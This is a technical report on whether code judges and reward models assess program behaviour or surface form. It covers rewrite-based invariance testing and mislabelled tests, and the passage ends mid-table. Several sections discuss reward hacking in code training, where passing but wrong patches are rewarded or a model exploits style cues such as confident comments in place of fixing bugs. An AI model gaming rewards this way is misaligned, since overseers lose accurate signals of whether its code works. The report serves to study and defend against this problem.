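# Do code judges assess behaviour or form? Testing reward models and LLM judges on rewritten code

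## What a code judge is, and what should not change its verdict

A code judge is a machine-learning model that assesses whether a program is correct without running it. Its input is a description of a task and the source code that a person or another model wrote to carry it out. Its output is a verdict, a score, or a choice among several programs. Developers of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use code judges to grade generated programs and to pick the best of several attempts. They also use the judge's scores as rewards when training a model to write code, which makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring code.

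Running a program is the more obvious way to check whether it is correct. A unit test pairs an input with the output that a correct program must produce, and a program that passes a thorough set of tests is probably right. But good tests are scarce. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *CodeScaler* that they typically come from programming contests, and the collection they used holds about 24,000 problems. Synthetic collections hold more than 400,000, but their quality is lower. A model that they trained on synthetic problems averaged 11.5 on their benchmarks, while the same model trained on about half as many contest problems averaged 14.4. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) add in *Themis* that tests need self-contained programs, and most real code has external dependencies. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that tests also cannot distinguish between two patches that pass the same number of them,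 while a learned score can.

A judge needs no test suite, and it is fast. Zhu and colleagues' judge picked among candidate programs about as well as methods that generate and run tests, with a tenth of the delay. A judge is still a second choice where good tests exist. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) presents its judge as an alternative for projects without well-maintained test data, and even that judge was trained on tested patches. This report examines a further drawback. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), methods that do not execute code are sometimes sensitive to stylistic patterns unrelated to whether the code works.

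### Three kinds of judge

A *prompted judge* is a general language model with an instruction to assess code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, used a typical prompt. It contains the task description and the code, tells the model to work through the program's logic (perhaps by simulating key parts), and requests a brief explanation followed by one word, correct or incorrect. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, write the general scheme as

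$$J \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}(p \oplus r \oplus q),$$

where $p$ is the programming task, $r$ the code, $q$ the instruction to act as a judge, and $\oplus$ whatever formatting joins them into one prompt.

To compare two programs, the user puts both into $r$ and asks which is better. Alternatively, the model can mark each program separately, say from one to five, and the user picks the one with the higher mark. When Jiang and colleagues tried separate marking with ten models, between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied, although every pair held one correct and one incorrect program. Forcing a choice removes the ties, but the order of the programs then affects accuracy, which shifted by up to 14% depending on whether the correct program came first or second. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

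A *reward model* returns only a number. It is usually a language model with an extra layer, and the number comes from the last token (a small chunk of text) of the combined task and code. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes how the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Scoring one program takes one pass through the model, and comparing two takes two passes and a subtraction. Ranking a list means scoring every program and sorting. The best-of-N method, for example, generates N solutions, scores each, and keeps the top one. Because the model processes each program alone, the order of the candidates cannot affect their scores.

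Developers usually train reward models on pairs of programs for the same task $q$: a preferred one, $c^+$, and a rejected one, $c^-$. For correctness, the labels typically come from unit tests. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that the first program is the better one:

$$P(c^+ \succ c^- \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,c^+) - r(q,c^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

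Training adjusts the scoring function $r$ to make $-\log P$ small across all the pairs. If the right program scores 3 and the wrong one 1, the formula gives $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, and scores of 103 and 101 give the same result. Because only the difference matters, a raw score is not an absolute measurement, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses. The zero point can also differ between tasks, since both programs in a pair come from the same task. Getting a yes-or-no answer from such a model therefore requires a verdict threshold, the minimum score that counts as "correct". One way to avoid this problem is to train on single programs instead of pairs. *MARTI-MARS$^2$* (2026) includes a version that minimises the squared gap between $\sigma(r)$ and a label of 0 or 1, which makes $\sigma(r)$ an estimate of the chance that the program passes.

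The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for what the programs do. Using any feature that tends to separate $c^+$ from $c^-$ in the training data will lower the loss, including length and tidy naming if correct solutions happen to be longer or more tidily named. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to expect trouble, and adds that reward models often learn from small datasets, where accidental patterns are easy to pick up.

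A *generative verifier* writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, so it can look like a prompted judge, but its developers trained it to judge. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) gave their models a programming problem with two to five solutions, exactly one of them fully correct. The model reasoned and then gave the letter of the solution it chose. A right choice got a reward of 1 and a wrong one got 0, and training made rewarded responses more likely. To get a full ranking, they had the model compare every pair and counted wins, which takes ten comparisons for five solutions. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) instead has the model write the whole ranking at once, and rewards it for placing programs that pass their tests above programs that fail. A verifier can also score each program, as in *$V_1$* (2026), where 0 means certainly wrong and 1 means certainly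 right.

A code judge can use more than a task and a snippet. Most trained verifiers for patches to large codebases work from a fixed prompt, but the one in *Dockerless* (2026) first explores the surrounding repository with software tools. The requirements below also apply to this verifier.

### One function, written five ways

One example task is to write a Python function `longest_run(items)` that returns the length of the longest run of equal neighbouring items in a list, or 0 if the list is empty. Here is a correct solution.

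```python
def longest_run(items):
    best = 0
    current = 0  # length of the current run
    for i in range(len(items)):
        if i > 0 and items[i] == items[i - 1]:
            current += 1
        else:
            current = 1
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

Renaming replaces the identifiers consistently with others. The function keeps its own name, because whoever calls it relies on that name.

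```python
def longest_run(qz):
    wk = 0
    tb = 0  # length of the current run
    for e in range(len(qz)):
        if e > 0 and qz[e] == qz[e - 1]:
            tb += 1
        else:
            tb = 1
        wk = max(wk, tb)
    return wk
```

Minifying shortens the names and strips out the comment and every space that Python can do without.

```python
def longest_run(a):
 b=0;c=0
 for d in range(len(a)):
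  if d>0 and a[d]==a[d-1]:c+=1
  else:c=1
  b=max(b,c)
 return b
```

Padding adds code that has no effect on the result, in this case an uncalled function and an unused variable.

```python
def average(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)

def longest_run(items):
    best = 0
    current = 0  # length of the current run
    size = len(items)
    for i in range(len(items)):
        if i > 0 and items[i] == items[i - 1]:
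            current += 1
        else:
            current = 1
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

These four programs have the same *behaviour* but differ in *surface form*, which includes names, layout, comments, length and statements that have no effect. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) defines behaviour precisely by treating a program's meaning as a partial map from starting states to outputs. The map is partial because a program that never halts from a given starting state gives no output for it. Here, two programs behave alike when their maps agree on every input the task permits.

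The fifth version is wrong.

```python
def longest_run(items):
    best = 0
    current = 0  # length of the current run
    for i in range(len(items)):
        if i > 0 and items[i] == items[i - 1]:
            current += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, current)
            current = 1
    return best
```

The edit swaps two neighbouring lines and indents one of them by four more spaces. The program now updates `best` only when a new run begins, so it never checks the length of the last run. On `[1, 2, 2]`, the loop finishes with `current` at 2 and `best` still at 1, so the function returns 1.

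| Input | First four versions | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| `[]` | 0 | 0 |
| `[1, 2, 3]` | 1 | 1 |
| `[2, 2, 1]` | 2 | 2 |
| `[1, 2, 2]` | 2 | **1** |
| `[5, 5, 5]` | 3 | **0** |

The fifth version fails exactly when the last run is longer than all the earlier ones, yet its text is by far the closest to the original, with the same words, symbols and even comment. The minified version looks like a different program but is correct on every input. A judge that relies on resemblance to the original will rank the faulty fifth version above the correct minified one.

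### Invariance and discrimination

Write $J(\text{task}, \text{code})$ for a judge's verdict, and let $T$ be a behaviour-preserving change such as renaming. *Invariance* is the requirement that

$$J(\text{task}, T(\text{code})) = J(\text{task}, \text{code}) \quad \text{for every behaviour-preserving } T.$$

*Discrimination* is the requirement that

$$J(\text{task}, \text{right version}) \neq J(\text{task}, \text{wrong version}),$$

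with the favourable verdict going to the right version.

Invariance alone is easy to achieve. A judge that answers "correct" to everything is perfectly invariant, so renaming will never expose its flaw. *$V_1$* describes a failure of this kind in training, called the Safe Bet Collapse, in which a verifier learns to give every solution the same middling score, such as 0.5. The remedy was to reward only scores near 0 or 1.

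Discriminating between a handful of examples is easy too. A judge that only checks whether the line `best = max(best, current)` is indented by exactly eight spaces would accept the original and reject the fifth version. But it would also reject the original if `best` were renamed throughout, even though the program would behave the same. No judge can meet both requirements for all possible programs. By Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs whether they compute a given function. Real judges meet both requirements to some degree, and a tester has to measure each.

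To discriminate well, a judge must both reject buggy code and accept correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports on a benchmark in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, so most of them differ little in how well they catch bugs. But they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct modules. A judge at the upper end of that range is getting closer to a constant judge that always answers "incorrect". *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) treats whether the program is correct and whether the judge's verdict on it is correct as separate targets. That distinction is useful here because two matching verdicts on two equivalent programs may both be wrong.

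Requiring a reward model to give exactly equal scores is too strict, since a rewrite will nearly always change the score at least slightly. Wu and colleagues state the ideal as $RM(x,y) \approx RM(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and the tildes mark rewritten versions with the same meaning. They mainly test a weaker condition, that the ranking of a pair stays the same when both members are changed in the same way. Their reason is that a rewrite can make the style worse, which could justify a lower score from a general-purpose reward model, but here it makes the style of both members worse.

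That is a fair way to treat a general-purpose model, though it misses some failures. Suppose a reward model gives the right `longest_run` a score of 2.0 and the wrong one 1.5, and minifying lowers any program's score by one point. If both are minified, the right version still wins, 1.0 to 0.5, but if only the right one is minified, it loses, 1.0 to 1.5. Candidates in a best-of-N list are not all written in the same style, so a user is likely to meet the one-sided case.

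A judge cannot run the code, and careful names and comments are some evidence of a careful author, so there is a reasonable objection to requiring invariance. This evidence does seem to help a little. When Jiang and colleagues stripped the comments from candidate programs, the average accuracy of twelve judges fell from 70.3% to 69.3%. But it is evidence about where a program came from, and it holds only while good style and correct behaviour occur together. Selection and training tend to weaken that link. As Wu and colleagues warn, a model in training will exploit any accidental pattern the reward model has learned, and writing a confident comment is much easier than fixing a bug. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of prompted judges in software engineering, recommends testing for invariance rather than assuming it.

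All of this applies only to judging correctness. Jiang and colleagues separate judgements of functionality from judgements of quality, which covers readability and style, and a judge of readability *should* mark down the minified `longest_run`. Some models can judge both. Paul and colleagues trained theirs to score code on any of five criteria, including functional correctness and readability, and the user names the criterion in the prompt. If such a model gives the minified version a lower score, the first thing to check is which criterion the user named.

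## Settling which code is correct by running tests

To check a judge's verdict on a program, a tester has to know whether the program is correct, and the usual way to find out is to run it. Changes in form don't affect the result of running the code, just as they shouldn't affect the judge's verdict. Before Python runs `longest_run`, it discards the comments, reduces the indentation to a block structure and gives each local variable a numbered slot. The names `best`, `wk` and `b` in the original, renamed and minified versions all become the same slot. The four correct versions therefore return the same answer for every input.

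Renaming or padding code can change its test results in a few cases. A test that calls `longest_run(items=[1, 2, 2])` passes on the original and crashes on the renamed version, which has no parameter called `items`. Passing the list by position avoids this. A rewrite can also change the output of a program that reads its own source text or variable names, and slow padding can push a program past a time limit. Otherwise test results depend only on behaviour, so they are the natural reference for a judge that should also ignore names and layout.

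### From solutions to labels

The tester first needs many solutions of mixed quality. Venkatkrishna and colleagues, whose verifier picks the one correct program from a short list, had weaker and stronger models write 50 solutions to each contest problem, in Python, C++ and Java.

Generated code may delete files, fill the memory or never stop, so testers run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access and use. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used SandboxFusion, an open-source sandbox that supports more than 20 languages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used it to build *CodeContests+*, a collection of contest problems with new tests. Since no general method can tell a slow program from one that will never halt, a sandbox stops any program still running at a fixed time limit and records a failure. Running code at scale takes a lot of computing power. Wang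 and colleagues checked 1.72 million contest submissions on about 200 tests each, which took more than 300 million runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

Each test also needs an expected answer, which usually comes from running a trusted reference solution on the input. A single stored answer isn't enough when several are acceptable. If a task asks for any order of $n$ jobs that respects their dependencies, there are up to $n!$ right answers. Wang and colleagues therefore supply a checker for each problem, a program that reads the input and the output and tests whether the output is acceptable.

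With test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the pass rate of a program $c$ is

$$\text{pass rate}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x_i)\ \text{is an acceptable answer for}\ x_i\big],$$

where a crash or a timeout counts as zero. The usual rule is that a program is correct only if its pass rate is 1. Anything lower is hard to interpret, because it depends on the choice of tests as much as on the program. The faulty `longest_run` gets three of the five inputs tabulated earlier right, for a pass rate of 0.6. With only the first three inputs its pass rate would be 1, and with only the last two it would be 0.

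Venkatkrishna and colleagues excluded programs that pass more than 90% of the tests but not all of them. The wrong candidates pass at most half of the tests in their easy lists and 70% to 90% in their hard lists. Each problem has about 25 tests, so a correct program that fails one or two defective tests still passes 96% or 92% and is left out rather than listed as wrong. The lists therefore also omit the wrong programs that come closest to passing, which are probably the hardest to judge.

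Patches to existing software also have to be checked for breaking code that already worked. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports in open-source Python projects, requires each patch to pass two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other group passes both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else.

### How tests go wrong

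A test suite can pass an incorrect program (a *false positive*) or fail a correct one (a *false negative*).

Suppose the only test for `longest_run` is `[1, 1, 2]`, with expected answer 2. The faulty version sets `best` to 2 when the run of 1s ends. It then skips the check on the last run, but that run has length 1, so the function still returns 2 and passes. The test `[1, 2, 2]` catches the bug, because the faulty version returns 1 instead of 2.

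Adding more tests of the first kind would not help much. The faulty version gives a wrong answer only when the last run is longer than every other. In lists of ten whole numbers, each drawn at random from 1 to 1,000, neighbours are rarely equal, so this happens in about one list in a thousand. A suite of a hundred such lists therefore misses the bug about nine times in ten. *AetherCode* (2025) likewise criticises methods that amass random data without covering special and corner cases.

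False negatives often come from errors in the reference solution. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and found such errors among other faults. One task, similar to `longest_run`, asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters. Its reference solution overwrites the running maximum instead of keeping the larger value, so it returns 0 for `'Aaa'`, where the right answer is 1. A correct program fails nearly half of the task's extra tests.

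| Task | Fault in the tests | Effect on correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of capitals | The reference solution has a bug | 48 of 102 tests demand a wrong answer |
| Sum of squares | Three inputs are decimals, though the task requires whole numbers | Whole-number code crashes on them |
| Removing names that start with a lowercase letter | The reference adds a condition that is not in the task | Code that follows the task fails 38 of 111 tests |
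| Balanced brackets | One test uses an empty string, which the task does not mention | A reasonable choice can fail |

Slow code is a related problem. Zhang describes a task where correct but slow solutions pass the small original tests and run out of time on the large extra ones. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) call inefficient programs that pass "slow positives". (Their test-writing system, *Themis*, is unrelated to Paul and colleagues' judge of the same name.) Whether a slow program is wrong depends on whether the task sets a time limit, and a judge can only be expected to reject it if the prompt states that limit.

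Tests for whole codebases are often too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks from a version of SWE-bench that software engineers had already screened. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. The share in the whole benchmark is lower, because the audit covered tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI also audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, and an automated review flagged 200 as broken while human reviewers flagged 249.

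In one task from the first audit, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. Many valid solutions don't have a function by that name, so they fail with an import error before any of their code runs. A study that renamed the function in a correct solution would get the same error and wrongly record that renaming had broken the program.

Patches that pass the tests can also be wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined coding attempts that had been used as training data because their patches passed the tests. Rajan took one attempt per task from 12 repositories. The task makers had planted the bugs, so each task's reference fix undoes the planted change. Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference fix and ran 873 of the others to compare their behaviour with it. On an input that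 the bug report describes, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference fix. Most of those differences were harmless, such as a different ordering or format. A language model reviewed each case and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these loaded only 400 of the 589 syntax highlighters it should have. When a second model also reviewed the cases, both models judged 6.4% to be wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% to be wrong. No person labelled the cases, so these figures are estimates. A second training set gave 5.4%.

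Rajan's results are also a reason not to compare programs with a reference too strictly. Of the 873 patches, 60.7% differed from the reference fix on at least one input tried in the audit, mostly on inputs that the report did not mention. A tester who required identical behaviour everywhere would have counted all of these patches as wrong.

### Screening a test suite

A tester can measure both kinds of error by running the tests on programs whose status is already known. *AetherCode* gives the standard formulas:

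$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{correct solutions that pass}}{\text{all correct solutions}}, \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{\text{incorrect solutions that fail}}{\text{all incorrect solutions}}.$$

A low true positive rate (TPR) usually means that some tests are wrong, and a low true negative rate (TNR) usually means that the tests cover too little. Wang and colleagues measured both rates for 10,166 problems, using up to 100 accepted and 100 rejected submissions from real contests for each problem.

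The starting point was CodeContests, a large older collection of programming problems. Its makers produced many of the tests by altering existing inputs, which often breaks the rules of the problem. For example, an altered input might contain circular dependencies where the problem promises none. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests were valid. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions and at least 90% of incorrect ones, so an "incorrect" label on those problems is almost no evidence that a program is wrong.

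To replace these tests, Wang and colleagues had one language-model agent write a program to generate inputs, including awkward cases, and another write a validator to check each input against the rules. Inputs that failed went back to the first agent with the reason. The new collection had about a quarter as many tests as the original, but over 80% more problems that met a given standard on both rates.

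Adding tests can make a correct program more likely to be rejected, because it must pass every one. If each test independently has a 0.2% chance of rejecting correct code, a correct program passes 25 tests about 95% of the time, but 100 tests only about 82% of the time. *CodeContests-O* (2026) found this kind of trade-off. Generating three to five times as many tests with Wang and colleagues' method raised the average true negative rate (the share of incorrect solutions that fail) to 89.35%, from 81.52% for the original CodeContests, but the true positive rate (the share of correct solutions that pass) fell. Tests refined with feedback did better on both, with a true positive rate of 89.37% and a true negative rate of 90.89%. Wang and colleagues had found that more tests helped, but they counted the problems on which both rates reached a threshold, and that count can rise while the average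 true positive rate falls.

Anyone who adds tests should run them on the reference solution first. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to catch specific wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests failed on the human fix. However, this check cannot find a bug in the reference itself. In the task about capital letters, the faulty reference passes all the faulty tests.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues filtered their problems by these measures. They kept a problem from *CodeContests+* only if both rates were above 0.9 and it had at least five tests, and they dropped problems with a time limit over three seconds. That left 4,903 problems. It is a sensible filter, but a rate of 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds. What matters for labelling is the share of passing programs that are really correct, which also depends on how many of the solutions were correct to begin with. If that share is $\pi$,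 Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{TNR})}.$$

| Share of solutions that are correct | Share of passing solutions that are correct, if TPR = TNR = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |

A weak model may well solve a hard problem only one time in ten, and then half of the programs labelled "correct" could be wrong. This is the worst case the filter allows, and problems with higher rates have fewer mislabelled programs. The rates also come from human submissions, and a language model's mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. *AetherCode* reached 100% on both rates by having experts improve the tests, but only for the solutions it had collected.

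### Training on loose and strict tests

Zhang's study measured how such errors affect training when tests supply the rewards. MBPP has about three original tests per task, and an extended set called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same 250 tasks, with five random seeds and 400 training steps each. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, the other for passing the extra ones. Everything else was identical, and Zhang had preregistered the main comparison.

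Using strict tests as the reward made little difference to what the model could do. On 292 tasks kept out of training and graded with extra tests, the strictly rewarded model scored 0.20 percentage points higher. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, below the registered margin of 1.5.

The loosely rewarded model collected 8.37 points more reward during training, without any matching gain on new tasks. The excess was concentrated in tasks with weak tests. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 solutions per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On tasks with at least one such false positive, 45.9% of the solutions rewarded in training were also false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. This check takes little compute, and a tester can use it to find the tasks whose labels need attention.

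A correct program could fail the extra tests because of the faults shown in the table. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong code, with an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest failed because of defective tests, invalid inputs, disputed readings of the task or time limits. The first round of this audit put the share of wrong code at 68.84%, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave shares of 45.37% and 62.78%. These shares were exploratory results, unlike the comparison of the two training runs.

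The small gap may not hold for larger models or longer tasks, since the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short. Zhang did train two of the models for 800 steps and saw no growth in false positives, although for one of them the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise. One likely reason for the small effect is that the untrained models already made the same mistakes, which the loose tests merely failed to discourage. Wrong labels matter more when evaluating a judge, because each one directly affects the judge's score.

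### What wrong labels do to a judge's score

Suppose 1,000 programs passed their tests, but 100 of them are wrong on some input that nobody tried. If judges are scored against the test results, a perfect judge scores 90% because it rejects those 100 programs, while a judge that answers "correct" to everything scores 100%.

More generally, let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong programs among those labelled correct, $a$ the share of right programs that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of these wrong programs that it accepts. Its measured accuracy on the "correct" items is

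$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,b.$$

The second term counts the judge's mistakes as successes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a judge that accepts 95% of the right programs and 80% of the wrong ones scores 93.5%, which is higher than the perfect judge's score. Wrong labels among the programs labelled incorrect have the opposite effect and favour a judge that rejects too many programs.

This matters in practice because strong judges can spot many of these programs. Zhang had two large models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read solutions by small models without running them. Some solutions were correct, and others were wrong but had passed the original tests. Given one of each, GPT-5.6 would rate the correct one higher about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. If the labels came only from the original tests, many of these models' correct rejections would count as errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro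 did much worse on solutions it had written itself, at about 62%, though those came from a different set of programs. Correcting only the labels that the judge under test disputes would raise its score and leave in place the mistakes it shares with the tests. A separate set of tests, or a person reading a random sample, avoids that bias.

The flip rate needs no labels, because it compares a judge's verdict on a program with its verdict on a rewritten version. If minifying changes the verdict on 60 of the 1,000 programs, the flip rate is 6%, regardless of which programs are correct. The tester does need labels to find out whether the flips made the judge less accurate. Suppose all 60 verdicts changed from "correct" to "incorrect". Measured against the labels, the judge made 60 new errors and its accuracy fell by six points. But if 40 of the 60 programs were among the 100 wrong ones, the judge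 lost 20 right verdicts and gained 40, so its true accuracy rose by two points. Changing verdicts after minification is still a fault, but the labels show a drop in accuracy when accuracy actually rose.

Wrong labels probably affect flips out of proportion to their number, because a program that is right on almost every input is also a borderline case for a judge, and borderline verdicts flip most easily. A tester can check the size of this effect by repeating the analysis with only the programs that pass a second, stricter test suite. If the harm from minifying shrinks a great deal, wrong labels caused part of it.

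### What tests leave out

The most obvious gap is the inputs nobody tried, but a tester can nearly close it for a function as small as `longest_run`. The function compares only neighbouring items, so lists of zeros and ones contain every pattern of equal and unequal neighbours. There are 2,047 such lists with up to ten items, and a short script can compare the function with an independent solution on all of them.

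```python
from itertools import groupby, product

def reference(items):
    return max((len(list(g)) for _, g in groupby(items)), default=0)

for n in range(11):
    for bits in product([0, 1], repeat=n):
        assert longest_run(list(bits)) == reference(bits), bits
```

The four correct versions pass. The faulty one fails on the second list, `[0]`, where it returns 0 instead of 1. The script cannot detect an error that appears only on lists of eleven or more items, and most programs have far too many possible inputs to test this way.

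Other code is hard to run. A function from a large project may need a database, a particular version of a library or a network connection, and a test can fail because one of these is missing. OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or the Python version. The documentation of *Code-R1*, a project for training models on code, recommends checking both the data and the sandbox before use, since a mismatch between them produces wrong rewards. Running the reference solution is a simple way to check both. Rajan dropped a task whose human fix failed in the test setup, and ran each human fix twice to exclude inputs whose results differed between the runs. But dropping code that will not run leaves mostly small, self-contained programs, and a judge's results on them may not carry over to the code that testers cannot run, where a judge would be most useful.

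Some tasks do not define the right answer for every input. In Python, the value NaN ("not a number") is not equal to itself. Given a list that holds the same NaN object twice, `longest_run` returns 1, while the reference in the script returns 2 because it uses `groupby`, which treats an object as equal to itself without comparing values. The task description refers to runs of "equal" items without specifying whether a NaN counts as equal to itself. A tester can exclude such inputs or amend the task, but shouldn't call either program wrong.

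In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba treats this as part of a wider problem. They write that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent", and they call a test-based reward *faithful* only when it has no false positives or false negatives, measured against what the person wanted. This requires that the instruction express the intended task clearly enough and that the tests check what the instruction asks for. Some of their tasks failed the first requirement because they referred to private Slack discussions. Others failed the second, for example because the tests required a typing error in the output.

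To find such tasks, the team built an agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. They compared its verdicts with those of human annotators, using a score out of 100 that combines how many of its verdicts are right with how many cases it finds. The agent scored 91 to 95 on whether instructions were clear, but only 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched them. The second judgement is harder because the agent has to work out what the tests check. The team also found far more faulty tasks among those their model never solved. A task that no solution passes is therefore worth inspecting before anyone uses its labels, but its tests are not necessarily at fault. Zhang came across tasks where every training run failed because the model kept making the same wrong assumption.

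## Rewriting code without changing what it does

Once tests have shown which programs are correct, the tester can rewrite each one, give the judge the new version and see whether the verdict changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It checks that the outputs for two related inputs are related as expected (here, that they match), so it works even when nobody knows the correct output for either. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers that used it on machine-learning models of code, and counted 121 different rewrites. Renaming appeared in 86.5% of the papers, dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) in 64.5%, and changes to loops and branches in 58%. Fewer than a tenth of the papers edited comments.

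The approach is valid only if the rewrite doesn't change what the code does. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) treated renaming and dead code as safe to apply "without any semantic analysis". Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, give reason to doubt that. They collected 94 rewrites from 28 papers, took implementations of 39 of them from four public repositories, and ran these on functions from open-source C and C++ projects. They then checked up to 20 outputs of each rewrite by hand and found that 23 of the 39 had changed what at least one function did. A single bad output was enough to fail a rewrite, so the share of rewritten functions that were wrong may be much lower than 23 in 39. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, surveyed 93 studies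 and also warn that many publicly shared rewrites accidentally change the meaning of code, which makes them hard to reuse.

### Renaming

A renamer should work on the parsed program, not on its text. Replacing the letter `i` throughout the text of `longest_run` would also damage `if` and `items`, and a search for whole words still hits comments and strings. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, in which each name is a separate node. The procedure is then:

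1. List the names in each scope, the region of a program in which a name refers to one particular variable. Python's `symtable` module does this.
2. Leave alone any name that something else relies on, such as the function the tests call, built-in functions like `len`, and imported names.
3. Give every other variable a new name that is not a keyword and that the program does not already use.
4. Replace the definition and every use in that scope, including uses inside nested functions.

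Some mistakes stop the program at once. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) renames a local variable to `var`, which Python and Java accept, but `var` is a keyword in JavaScript and Go, where the program would no longer compile. Collisions are more dangerous. Suppose a careless renamer shortens both `best` and `current` to `b`:

```python
def longest_run(a):
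    b = 0
    b = 0
    for d in range(len(a)):
        if d > 0 and a[d] == a[d - 1]:
            b += 1
        else:
            b = 1
        b = max(b, b)
    return b
```

This program raises no errors, but it returns the length of the *last* run. It gives the right answer for four of the five inputs used earlier (`[]`, `[1, 2, 3]`, `[1, 2, 2]` and `[5, 5, 5]`) and the wrong answer for `[2, 2, 1]`.

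Renaming also breaks code that looks up names while running. Keyword arguments cause this problem inside programs as well as in tests. If a helper's parameter `limit` becomes `q`, every call that passes `limit=3` must change too. Python's `getattr(obj, "limit", 10)` is worse because it fails silently. It fetches the attribute called `limit`, or returns 10 if there is none. Renaming the attribute doesn't change the string, so the program then uses 10 without raising an error. The simplest remedy is to skip programs that use such features. Hort and colleagues encountered a similar problem in C, where one published renamer did not account for functions that contain assembly code.

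### Minifying

Minifying code removes comments, cuts whitespace and shortens names. A tokenizer, which splits the text into words and symbols, can distinguish a comment from a `#` inside a string. A few comments affect the program. In Go, a line beginning `//go:embed` loads a file into a variable, and deleting it leaves the variable empty. Python's docstrings look like comments but are strings that the program can read. Deleting a function's docstring causes a syntax error if the function's body contains nothing else.

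How much whitespace can be removed depends on the language. Python needs at least one space of indentation per level. JavaScript mostly ignores line breaks, but a line break right after `return` ends the statement, so the function returns `undefined`. Removing that break makes the function return the expression on the next line instead. Shortening names carries all the risks of renaming.

### Padding

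Padding adds unused variables, functions that nothing calls, or branches that never run. In their test of prompted judges, Moon and colleagues put one uncalled function at the start of each program. They took ten such functions per language from verified solutions to unrelated contest problems, choosing ones that needed no imports and avoiding names already in the program.

Adding an unused variable can change what a program does, because Python still computes the variable's value. For example, adding `mean = sum(items) / len(items)` to `longest_run` makes it crash on the empty list. An added `print` statement changes the output and so fails any test that reads what the program prints, yet five of the 28 papers in Hort and colleagues' catalogue used added print statements as a behaviour-preserving change. Padding that draws a random number changes all the random numbers drawn after it, and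 padding inside a loop may make a program exceed its time limit.

Even code that never runs can matter. Python decides which variables are local by reading the whole function, including its unreachable parts. Inserting

```python
    if False:
        max = 0
```

into `longest_run` makes `max` a local variable with no value, and the function crashes when it reaches `max(best, current)`. An unreachable `yield` turns the function into a generator, so that it no longer returns a number at all. The padding should therefore use only fresh names, do no input or output, and contain no statement that changes what kind of function surrounds it.

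### Structural rewrites

Structural rewrites change how a program's logic is written, so they test whether a judge depends on familiar constructions as well as familiar names. The table shows some that appear in Asgari and colleagues' review and in De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*. Each preserves the program's behaviour only under a certain condition.

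| Rewrite | Example | When it changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|
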